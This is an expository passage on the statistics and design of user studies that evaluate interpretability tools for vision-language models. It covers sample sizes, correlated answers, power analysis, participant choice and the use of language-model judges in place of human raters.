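We can also analyse the result by counting answers instead of people. The full-tool group got 49 of 60 predictions right and the other group got 33 of 60. If we treat all 120 answers as independent, p is about 0.002.

But a person's answers are not independent. If one of the three people is unusually careful, all 20 of her answers are more likely to be right, and we would be counting her carefulness 20 times. The usual correction divides the number of answers by

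1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. If ρ is 0.05, the 60 answers are worth about 31 independent ones, and p rises to about 0.02. If ρ is 0.1, they are worth about 21, and p is about 0.07.

The published scores suggest that ρ was small. Within the five groups, people's scores on the VQA test had a standard deviation of about 8 points, while chance alone would produce about 10 if every item were equally difficult. But 15 people are not enough to estimate ρ precisely, and researchers can't assume it is zero.

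Answers to the same item are also related. If the heatmap for one photograph happens to be very clear, all three people will probably get that item right. A mixed-effects model accounts for both kinds of similarity at once:

log-odds of a correct answer = baseline + tool + person + item + (tool × item)

The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. The "tool" term is the tool's average benefit, which researchers want to know. The "person" term is how much better or worse than average a participant is, and the "item" term is how easy an item is. The "tool × item" term is how much more or less the tool helps on that item than on others. The model treats the last three terms as random draws and estimates how widely each one varies. The more they vary, the more uncertain the estimate of the tool's benefit.

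This lets researchers use every answer without treating each one as if it came from a different person and concerned a different item. The model can't make up for a shortage of participants, though, because it has to estimate how much people differ, and six people are too few for that.

### More items do not replace more people

Suppose people's true accuracy with a tool averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points between people, and all the items are equally difficult. We can then calculate how far a group's average would typically be from 70%.

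| Participants | Items each | Total answers | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 8.2 points |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 6.3 points |
| 3 | unlimited | unlimited | 5.8 points |
| 15 | 20 | 300 | 3.7 points |

Testing each participant on more items makes that person's score more precise, but the average still depends on who took part. With 300 answers in total, 15 people answering 20 items each give a much more precise average than three people answering 100 each.

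Adding participants can't make up for having too few items. Suppose the tool's benefit averages 10 points but varies between items with a standard deviation of 15. With 20 items, the estimated benefit would have a margin of error of about 6.6 points, even with unlimited participants, because the tool may be unusually helpful on those 20 items. With 100 items, the margin would be about 2.9 points.

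Liang and colleagues conclude that 20 items are a reliable sample because their check with 100 items gave a score of 80%, which is "reliably within the range" of the 81.7 ± 2.9 they found with 20. But the 2.9 points measure how much three people differed on the same 20 items, not how much the score would change with 20 different items.

A single close match is also weak evidence. If all participants gave the same answers as each other, a 20-item test would provide only 20 independent results. With a true accuracy of 80%, their score on a random set of 20 items would be between 75% and 85% about 60% of the time. The match would therefore be fairly likely even if 20 items were an unreliable sample.

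Liang and colleagues could make better use of the 100 items by repeatedly drawing 20 of them at random and reporting how much the score varies.

### How uncertain is an agreement score?

Agreement scores need a margin of error too. In the error-sorting study, five people with MultiViz sorted ten CLEVR errors with an alpha of 0.67. We can estimate the uncertainty by resampling the errors, a method known as bootstrapping:

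1. Write each error and its five labels on a card.
2. Draw ten cards at random, putting each card back after drawing it. Some errors will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Calculate alpha for the ten cards drawn.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The paper doesn't list the individual labels, so this example is invented, with a similar alpha. All five people agree on seven of the ten errors and split three to two on the other three. Each split error has 6 disagreeing pairs of labels out of 10, so 18 of the 100 pairs across all ten errors disagree. If 30 of the 50 labels are "interaction" and the other two categories have 10 each, the expected disagreement is 0.571. Alpha is 1 − 0.18/0.571, or 0.69.

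A random draw of ten cards may contain anywhere from zero to six split errors. We hold the expected disagreement at 0.571 to keep the arithmetic simple, although a computer would recalculate it for every draw.

| Number of errors, 30% of them split | 95% interval for alpha |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 to 1.00 |
| 23 | 0.50 to 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.59 to 0.78 |

With only ten errors, the labels could be anywhere from very unreliable to perfectly reliable, so it means little that MultiViz's alpha of 0.67 on CLEVR is at Krippendorff's limit for tentative conclusions or higher than the 0.60 on VQA 2.0. The difference from the group without displays, whose alpha was 0.05, is large enough that it is probably real. Researchers could check this by repeatedly resampling the errors, using each sample for both groups, and calculating the difference in alpha each time.

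Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they account for the study's choice of errors but not its choice of five participants.

### How many people does it take to detect a 10-point gain?

A power calculation estimates how many participants a study needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Few researchers do one. Ortloff and colleagues cite a count in which 5 of 519 experimental CHI papers used power analysis.

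Suppose people are right 60% of the time without a tool and 70% with it. There are two separate groups of equal size, the threshold for significance is a two-sided p of 0.05, and the researchers want an 80% chance of a significant result. If all answers are independent, the number of answers needed in each group is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 354

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The second bracket is the variance of the answers, and 0.1 is the gain. If each person answers 20 items, each group would need 18 people.

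To allow for correlated answers, we multiply by the same factor as before, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

| Correlation between a person's answers (ρ) | People per group, 20 items each | People per group, 100 items each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 35 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 52 | 39 |
| 0.2 | 85 | 74 |

The numbers are based on the assumption that the tool helps equally on all items. If it doesn't, and the researchers want to draw conclusions about items they didn't test, they need more items as well. The 4 in the first row is realistic only if people don't differ at all.

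Halving the gain a study is meant to detect roughly quadruples the number of people needed. In the VLM example, detecting the 4-point difference between the real heatmap and confidence alone (66% and 70%) would require 107 people per group if their answers are independent, or 208 if ρ is 0.05.

MultiViz had three people per group. Even if their answers had been independent, the true gain would have had to be at least about 24 points to give the study an 80% chance of a significant result. Significant results from a study this small also tend to exaggerate the true effect. With 60 independent answers per group, a difference has to be at least about 17 points to be significant, so if the true gain is 10 points, any significant gain will overstate it by at least 7 points.

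A simpler design would have helped without taking more time. Liang and colleagues spent their 35 hours on five groups for each of three datasets. In the same time, they could have tested about 22 people in each of two groups on one dataset. With a ρ of 0.05, such a study could have detected a gain of about 12.5 points, but it could not have evaluated the individual stages.

Researchers who do calculate power often assume a conventional "medium" effect. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of explanations for credit limits, used this convention to set a target of 53 people per condition, or 318 in total. The researchers recruited 320 people online and paid each of them $6.10 for about 15 minutes, which came to less than $2,000. A sample that size would be harder to afford for a study like MultiViz, whose sessions took longer and involved an instructor. It is also better to base the calculation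 on the smallest gain that would make the tool worth using, since a conventional effect size may be unrelated to what users need.

The conventions for medium and large effects are easy to mix up. With 17 people in a within-subjects experiment, an ordinary paired t-test has about a 49% chance of detecting an average difference of half a standard deviation (a medium effect) and about an 87% chance of detecting one of 0.8 standard deviations (a large effect). Caine gives 49% as the chance of detecting a large effect, but that seems to be the figure for a medium one.

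### Many comparisons and flexible rules

Comparing every pair among five groups takes ten tests. If a tool has no effect, ten independent tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one p < 0.05. The real chance is somewhat lower because the pairs share groups. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005 here. A permutation test needs at least six people per group to reach that threshold, since the lowest possible p with five per group is 0.008.

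When *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies (Extended Version)* (2020) recalculated the results of published studies, 67 of 232 significant results were no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers can avoid much of this loss by choosing one main comparison in advance and presenting the others as exploratory.

Excluding participants can also change a result, especially in small groups. In the MultiViz group with scores of 55%, 75% and 85%, the average was 71.7%. If the researchers had dropped the lowest scorer for not paying attention, the average would have risen to 80%, almost as high as with the full tool. There is no sign that they excluded anyone, but this is why researchers should set exclusion rules before they see the scores.

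In their 2026 study of vision models, Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 people and kept the 377 who passed at least four of six practice trials, answered all four attention checks correctly, and finished in a normal amount of time. Excluding people for failing attention checks is uncontroversial, but excluding them for failing practice trials is riskier if the practice requires them to understand the explanations, because the study would then drop the people the tool confused most. Reporting the number of exclusions in each condition would reveal this problem. Researchers also need to recruit enough people to allow for exclusions. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of predictive policing, needed about 179 participants according to its power analysis. It recruited 209 and had 180 left after attention checks.

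Preregistration means publishing the main comparison, the exclusion rules and the sample size before collecting data, so readers can check that the researchers didn't choose them afterwards. It also prevents researchers from adding participants until the result becomes significant. If they test their data five times at equal intervals and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

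### More features or more repetitions?

Studies of a model's internal features also have to choose, for a fixed number of judgements, between testing many features once and testing a few features many times. Colin and colleagues ran a pilot on 80 single units of DINOv2, then simulated smaller studies by repeatedly sampling subsets of the data. The average score on the full data was 0.5555.

| Simulated study | Average score | Standard deviation |
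|---|---|---|
| 10 units, all judgements | 0.5586 | 0.0291 |
| 30 units, all judgements | 0.5541 | 0.0142 |
| 60 units, all judgements | 0.5552 | 0.0057 |
| 80 units, one image, one trial each | 0.5475 | 0.0376 |
| 80 units, one image, three trials each | 0.5484 | 0.0278 |
| 80 units, ten images, one trial each | 0.5509 | 0.0083 |

They conclude that the number of features matters more than the number of repetitions per feature for a stable estimate of how interpretable a model is, so they tested about 500 to 1,300 features per model in the main experiment.

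The pilot is weaker evidence for this than it appears from the table. A sample of 60 units contains three quarters of the 80 used for the reference score, so its score can hardly differ much from the reference. Consistent with this, the standard deviations shrink faster than they would if the units came from a very large population. The standard deviation for 60 units would then be about 0.013 instead of 0.0057. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the 80 units are only a stand-in for a much larger set. The table also doesn't give the total number of judgements in each simulated study, so we can't compare designs that use the same number.

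The conclusion is still right, because it follows from the same arithmetic as the choice between participants and items. If B is the variance between features, W the variance of a single judgement, F the number of features and r the number of judgements per feature, then

variance of the average = B/F + W/(F × r)

With a fixed total of F × r judgements, the second term stays the same, and the first is smallest when every judgement concerns a different feature. (This assumes that judging a new feature takes no longer than judging the same one again.)

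More than one person must describe each feature when researchers want to know about a particular feature or measure agreement. To score agreement, Colin and colleagues collected about three descriptions for each of roughly 300 features per model. In the MultiViz study, five people in each group named the same 12 features. With three people per feature, the same number of labels would have covered 20 features, and the researchers would probably have learned more about LXMERT's features in general, though less about each one.

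## Who should take part, and can a model stand in for them?

A large study can still mislead if its participants differ from the people who will use the tool. MultiViz is mainly for developers, and the participants in its study were fairly similar to them: science and engineering students and graduates with some knowledge of machine learning. None belonged to the research groups that built the tool, and none had heard of the project before their session. A colleague might have wanted the tool to succeed or already known how LXMERT tends to fail.

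However, Liang and colleagues also applied MultiViz to a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients, and they hope that people will use the tool in their own fields of research. Its success with engineering students doesn't show that a doctor could use it. Developers can't safely guess how doctors will react, either. *What is Interpretable?* (2018) compared how confident 14 doctors were in a medical decision-support system with how confident 30 computer scientists expected an average doctor to be. The computer scientists' expectations differed from the doctors' actual confidence, and extra evidence didn't always make the doctors more confident. The comparison covers only confidence, so it doesn't show which evidence would have improved the doctors' decisions.

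Participants' training matters as well as their background. The MultiViz participants had an instructor, while someone who downloads the tool gets written tutorials but has nobody to ask. That person is more like the crowd workers in the 2018 VQA experiment. To measure how much the instructor contributes, researchers could give half the participants an instructor and the other half only the written tutorials.

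### What interviews reveal

Wang, He and colleagues (2021) tested *M2Lens* with three experts who had not used it before. The tool shows how a speaker's words, voice and facial expressions influence a model's estimate of the speaker's sentiment, and whether these inputs reinforce or contradict one another. The experts spent 50 minutes diagnosing two models with it and then gave their opinions in individual interviews. They said it took them about 20 minutes to understand all its parts.

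The interviews produced information that a score would not have included. Two experts found one of the views too complicated, and one wanted to save his selections and return to them. Two also noticed that some of the models' largest errors came from the dataset, for example because a transcript didn't match its video.

But interviews can't establish whether an expert's conclusions are right. One expert decided that an older model, EF-LSTM, had learned nothing about sentiment from the words, because the tool gave little importance to words like "fantastic" and "excellent". He may be right, or the importance scores could be poor. Researchers could test this by giving the model transcripts from unrelated videos. If he is right, its accuracy should hardly change. He also expected the model to improve without information about voice pitch, which would be just as easy to test.

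Scores have the opposite weakness, because they don't show how people reached their answers. In the MultiViz simulation study, the group with the full tool scored highest. Participants said in interviews that some of the stages might be enough to work out the model's answer, and that further stages pointing to the same answer made them much more confident. Some of the displays may therefore add confidence without adding accuracy, which a researcher couldn't tell from the scores alone.

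### Data scientists who misread the charts

Recruiting experts doesn't guarantee that participants will understand a display. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company each examine a model that used a table of 1994 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The models were not multimodal. Six participants used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature so that people can read it. The other five used SHAP to explain a more complex model. Everyone received a printed tutorial.

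The researchers built six common problems into the data or the questions and counted how many participants noticed each one.

| Problem | How participants encountered it | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | For 10% of high earners, the average age (38) replaced the real one | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | The same kind of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two columns both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
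| Arbitrary categories | Working hours appeared in four broad bands | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | A question asked whether the model would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | A question asked how to improve the model, based on 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues report that participants noticed an average of 2.5 problems (the counts in the table imply 2.6). The scoring was generous, since any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. The average also overstates how much the charts helped, because most of the successes were on the last two problems, which a careful person could recognise almost without looking at a chart. Participants noticed the four faults in the data itself only 11 times out of a possible 44.

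They were still confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw that being 38 appeared to raise income more than any other age, said they didn't know why, and concluded that it made sense. But nobody did the task without a tool, so we can't tell whether the charts hid the faults or people would have missed them anyway.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw the real charts. The others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they must have paid some attention to the content. But they didn't differ significantly from the others in how ready they thought the model was for use. Across all groups, about two thirds rated its readiness above the midpoint.

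Kaur and colleagues interpret this as over-trust, and some participants said the charts had convinced them. Others relied on the models' performance figures and their own experience, which wasn't clearly unreasonable because the models were about 90% accurate. More experienced participants were less easily misled by the rearranged charts.

A study of a VLM heatmap could separate misreading from misplaced trust by first asking participants a few factual questions, such as what a bright region means. Kaur and colleagues included questions like this, and people using the additive model answered more of them correctly than people using SHAP. If a participant can't read the display, a poor score on the main task is weak evidence of whether the displayed information would be useful.

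### Sighted people in place of blind people

Blind people are an important group of VLM users, and they can't read a heatmap. When they ask a VLM about a photograph, they need explanations in words or numbers, preferably in a form that works with a screen reader. The reliance study that hid the image from its sighted participants reproduced only part of this situation.

Blind people and sighted study participants may have different ways of checking an answer. A sighted participant in an online study has only the question and the explanation. A blind person in their own kitchen can pick up the tin, shake it, remember what they bought, or take another photograph from a different angle, and so may catch mistakes that a sighted participant couldn't. But sighted participants know what photographs usually contain, which may help them spot an implausible description.

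The questions probably differ too. Questions from a standard dataset are about other people's photographs, and the answers don't affect the participant. Someone who wants to know whether milk has expired has a reason to be careful, and their photograph may be blurred or leave out the date. A more realistic study would recruit blind and low-vision people, let them ask about their own photographs, and record what they do before accepting an answer. Sighted participants could still help test whether the wording of an explanation is clear.

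### Does a simplified task predict real decisions?

Even the right participants may behave differently in a study than they would in normal use, because the task makes them pay attention to the explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this with photographs of meals. A simulated AI system with 75% accuracy said whether the share of fat on the plate was above a given percentage, and explained its answer with either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

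In the first experiment, 183 crowd workers did a model simulation task, in which they saw the true fat content and an explanation and predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 others made the decision about fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw the recommendation alone and 18 had no help. In both experiments, everyone who saw explanations saw both types.

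| | Predicting the AI's answer | Deciding for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that most people trusted more | Similar plates (58%) | Ingredient list (65%) |
| Explanation that most people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredient list (63%) |
| Accuracy when the AI made an error, with similar plates | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI made an error, with ingredient list | 41% | 48% |

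People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. Accuracy did not reverse, but when the AI was wrong, people deciding for themselves did 15 points better with similar plates than with a list of ingredients, a difference that did not appear in the simulation task. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

However, the simulation task was rather weak. Participants knew the true fat content, so anyone who used Ana's strategy of always giving the correct answer would have matched the AI 75% of the time. Participants averaged only 64% with either explanation. A simulation task in which explanations clearly helped might have predicted the actual decisions better. Those decisions were also somewhat artificial, because the crowd workers had no meal to plan.

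The size of the benefit also depends on how often the AI is wrong. When it was right, people did 3 points worse with similar plates than with the list, a difference that was not significant. Because the AI was right three quarters of the time, the overall advantage of similar plates was only about 1.5 points.

Buçinca and colleagues think that the simulation task forced people to study the explanations, whereas people making a decision could just take the AI's advice. Their third experiment offers some support. In it, 11 people, mostly graduate students, thought aloud while making the same decisions in person. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the simulation task. Describing their thoughts may have made them examine the explanations more closely. But students may also have different preferences from crowd workers, and 11 people are too few to separate the two possibilities.

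The MultiViz and M2Lens participants may have been unusually attentive, because someone who has just had a lesson, or who expects an interview about the tool, will probably study displays that a busy developer would skip. Crowd workers may instead pay too little attention. Their sessions in the meal experiments averaged 7 and 10 minutes, less time than the M2Lens experts needed just to learn their tool.

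### Replacing participants with software

Using software in place of human participants could remove most of the cost of these studies. Zimmermann and colleagues collected more than 130,000 responses to test 767 units, or about 170 per unit. At that rate, testing a dictionary of 10,000 features would require about 1.7 million responses.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) replaces the crowd workers in this forced-choice task with a model, which chooses between the two new photographs by measuring how similar each is to the reference images. The researchers compared several similarity measures as substitutes for human judgement. With the model, they could score directions, which are combinations of several units, as well as single units, even though they had no human results for directions.

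Even if the substitute faithfully approximates people's judgements, as the paper says, it is not necessarily a good test of understanding. Software that compares images could answer by elimination, as people sometimes do. If both do well on the same features, the reason may be that those features are easy to understand or that the wrong photographs are easy to rule out.

On other tasks, models and people respond differently to the same images. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) compared how well people and a model identified emotional expressions in images partly hidden using three interpretability methods. The model was more accurate than people when 6% of the pixels were visible, but with more than 45% visible, people made no mistakes and the model was right about 60% of the time. The choice of method also affected people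 more clearly than it affected the model. A researcher who tested only the model could have concluded that the three methods were about equally useful.

### A model judge and three researchers

Many recent studies use a language model as a judge to rate the quality of explanations. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, checked such a judge against people. They had four VLMs, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 VL 8B, classify images and explain their choices in four formats: ordinary sentences, lists of visible features, if-then rules and statements in formal logic. A small version of GPT-5 then rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on nine scales.

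Three researchers rated a sample of 192 explanations on the same scales, with two people rating each one. The table compares the judge's ratings with the average of the two human ratings. A rank correlation of 1 means the judge put the explanations in the same order as the people, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated.

| What the rating measures | Rank correlation | Average difference (points) |
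|---|---|---|
| Covers the main things in the image | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Is easy to understand | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Follows the required format | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Names features that separate the class from the alternatives | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Is logically coherent | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Uses specific details | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Is concise | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Makes only claims that are visible in the image | 0.38 | 0.47 |
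| Gets the number of things right | 0.23 | 0.87 |

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues consider 0.60 or more to be substantial agreement, which the judge reached on six scales. They attribute the low correlations for conciseness and visible claims to a lack of variety in the scores, most of which were close to 5. This is plausible, and it explains how the judge could differ from people by only 0.2 points on conciseness and still rank the explanations quite differently. But it also means the sample contained few invented details, so the comparison is weak evidence that the judge would notice them.

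The higher correlations may partly reflect differences between the formats. A quarter of the explanations were in formal logic, which the judge rated much lower than the other formats for coherence and for following instructions. Suppose people rated all 48 of these explanations below the other 144, and a judge gave every logic explanation a 3 and everything else a 5. This judge's scores wouldn't separate good explanations from bad ones within any format, but their rank correlation with people's ratings would be at least 0.75, slightly above the best result in the table. Reporting the correlation separately for each format would show how much of the agreement comes from differences between formats.

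It's also unclear how well a judge could do, because the paper doesn't report how closely the human raters agreed with one another. The choice of judge can matter too. When a Qwen model rated 3,504 of the explanations, its ratings for counting correlated at only 0.17 with the original judge's.

### Why matching people's ratings isn't enough

When human ratings are a poor guide to what helps people, a model judge that reproduces them perfectly is a poor guide too. In the experiment where people made their own decisions about meals, most of them preferred the list of ingredients. A judge that matched their preferences would recommend the list, although people with the list were much worse at noticing the AI's mistakes.

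The rating task used by Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues also differed from a user's task. The researchers saw correct predicted labels in green and wrong ones in red. Someone using the VLM would not have this colour code, and may read the explanation mainly to work out whether the answer is right. An explanation that seems specific and coherent to a person who knows the answer may persuade another person to accept a mistake.

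To predict whether an explanation helps, a model has to estimate how well a person would do with and without it. Hase and colleagues used a language model as an observer. It was better at imitating people's judgements of which explanations gave away the answer than at matching how much each explanation helped people.

A model can also use information that people can't. If the small network in the 2018 VQA experiment had replaced the crowd workers, the Grad-CAM heatmaps would have looked useful, although they didn't significantly help the workers.

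To test a simulated participant fairly, researchers would start with several displays already tested on people. They would have the simulated participant do the same task with each display and with none, then compare its gains with the human ones. The displays should be new to it, since a model could otherwise repeat published results from its training data. Two displays wouldn't be enough, because random guessing would rank them correctly half the time. It would rank five correctly only 1 time in 120.
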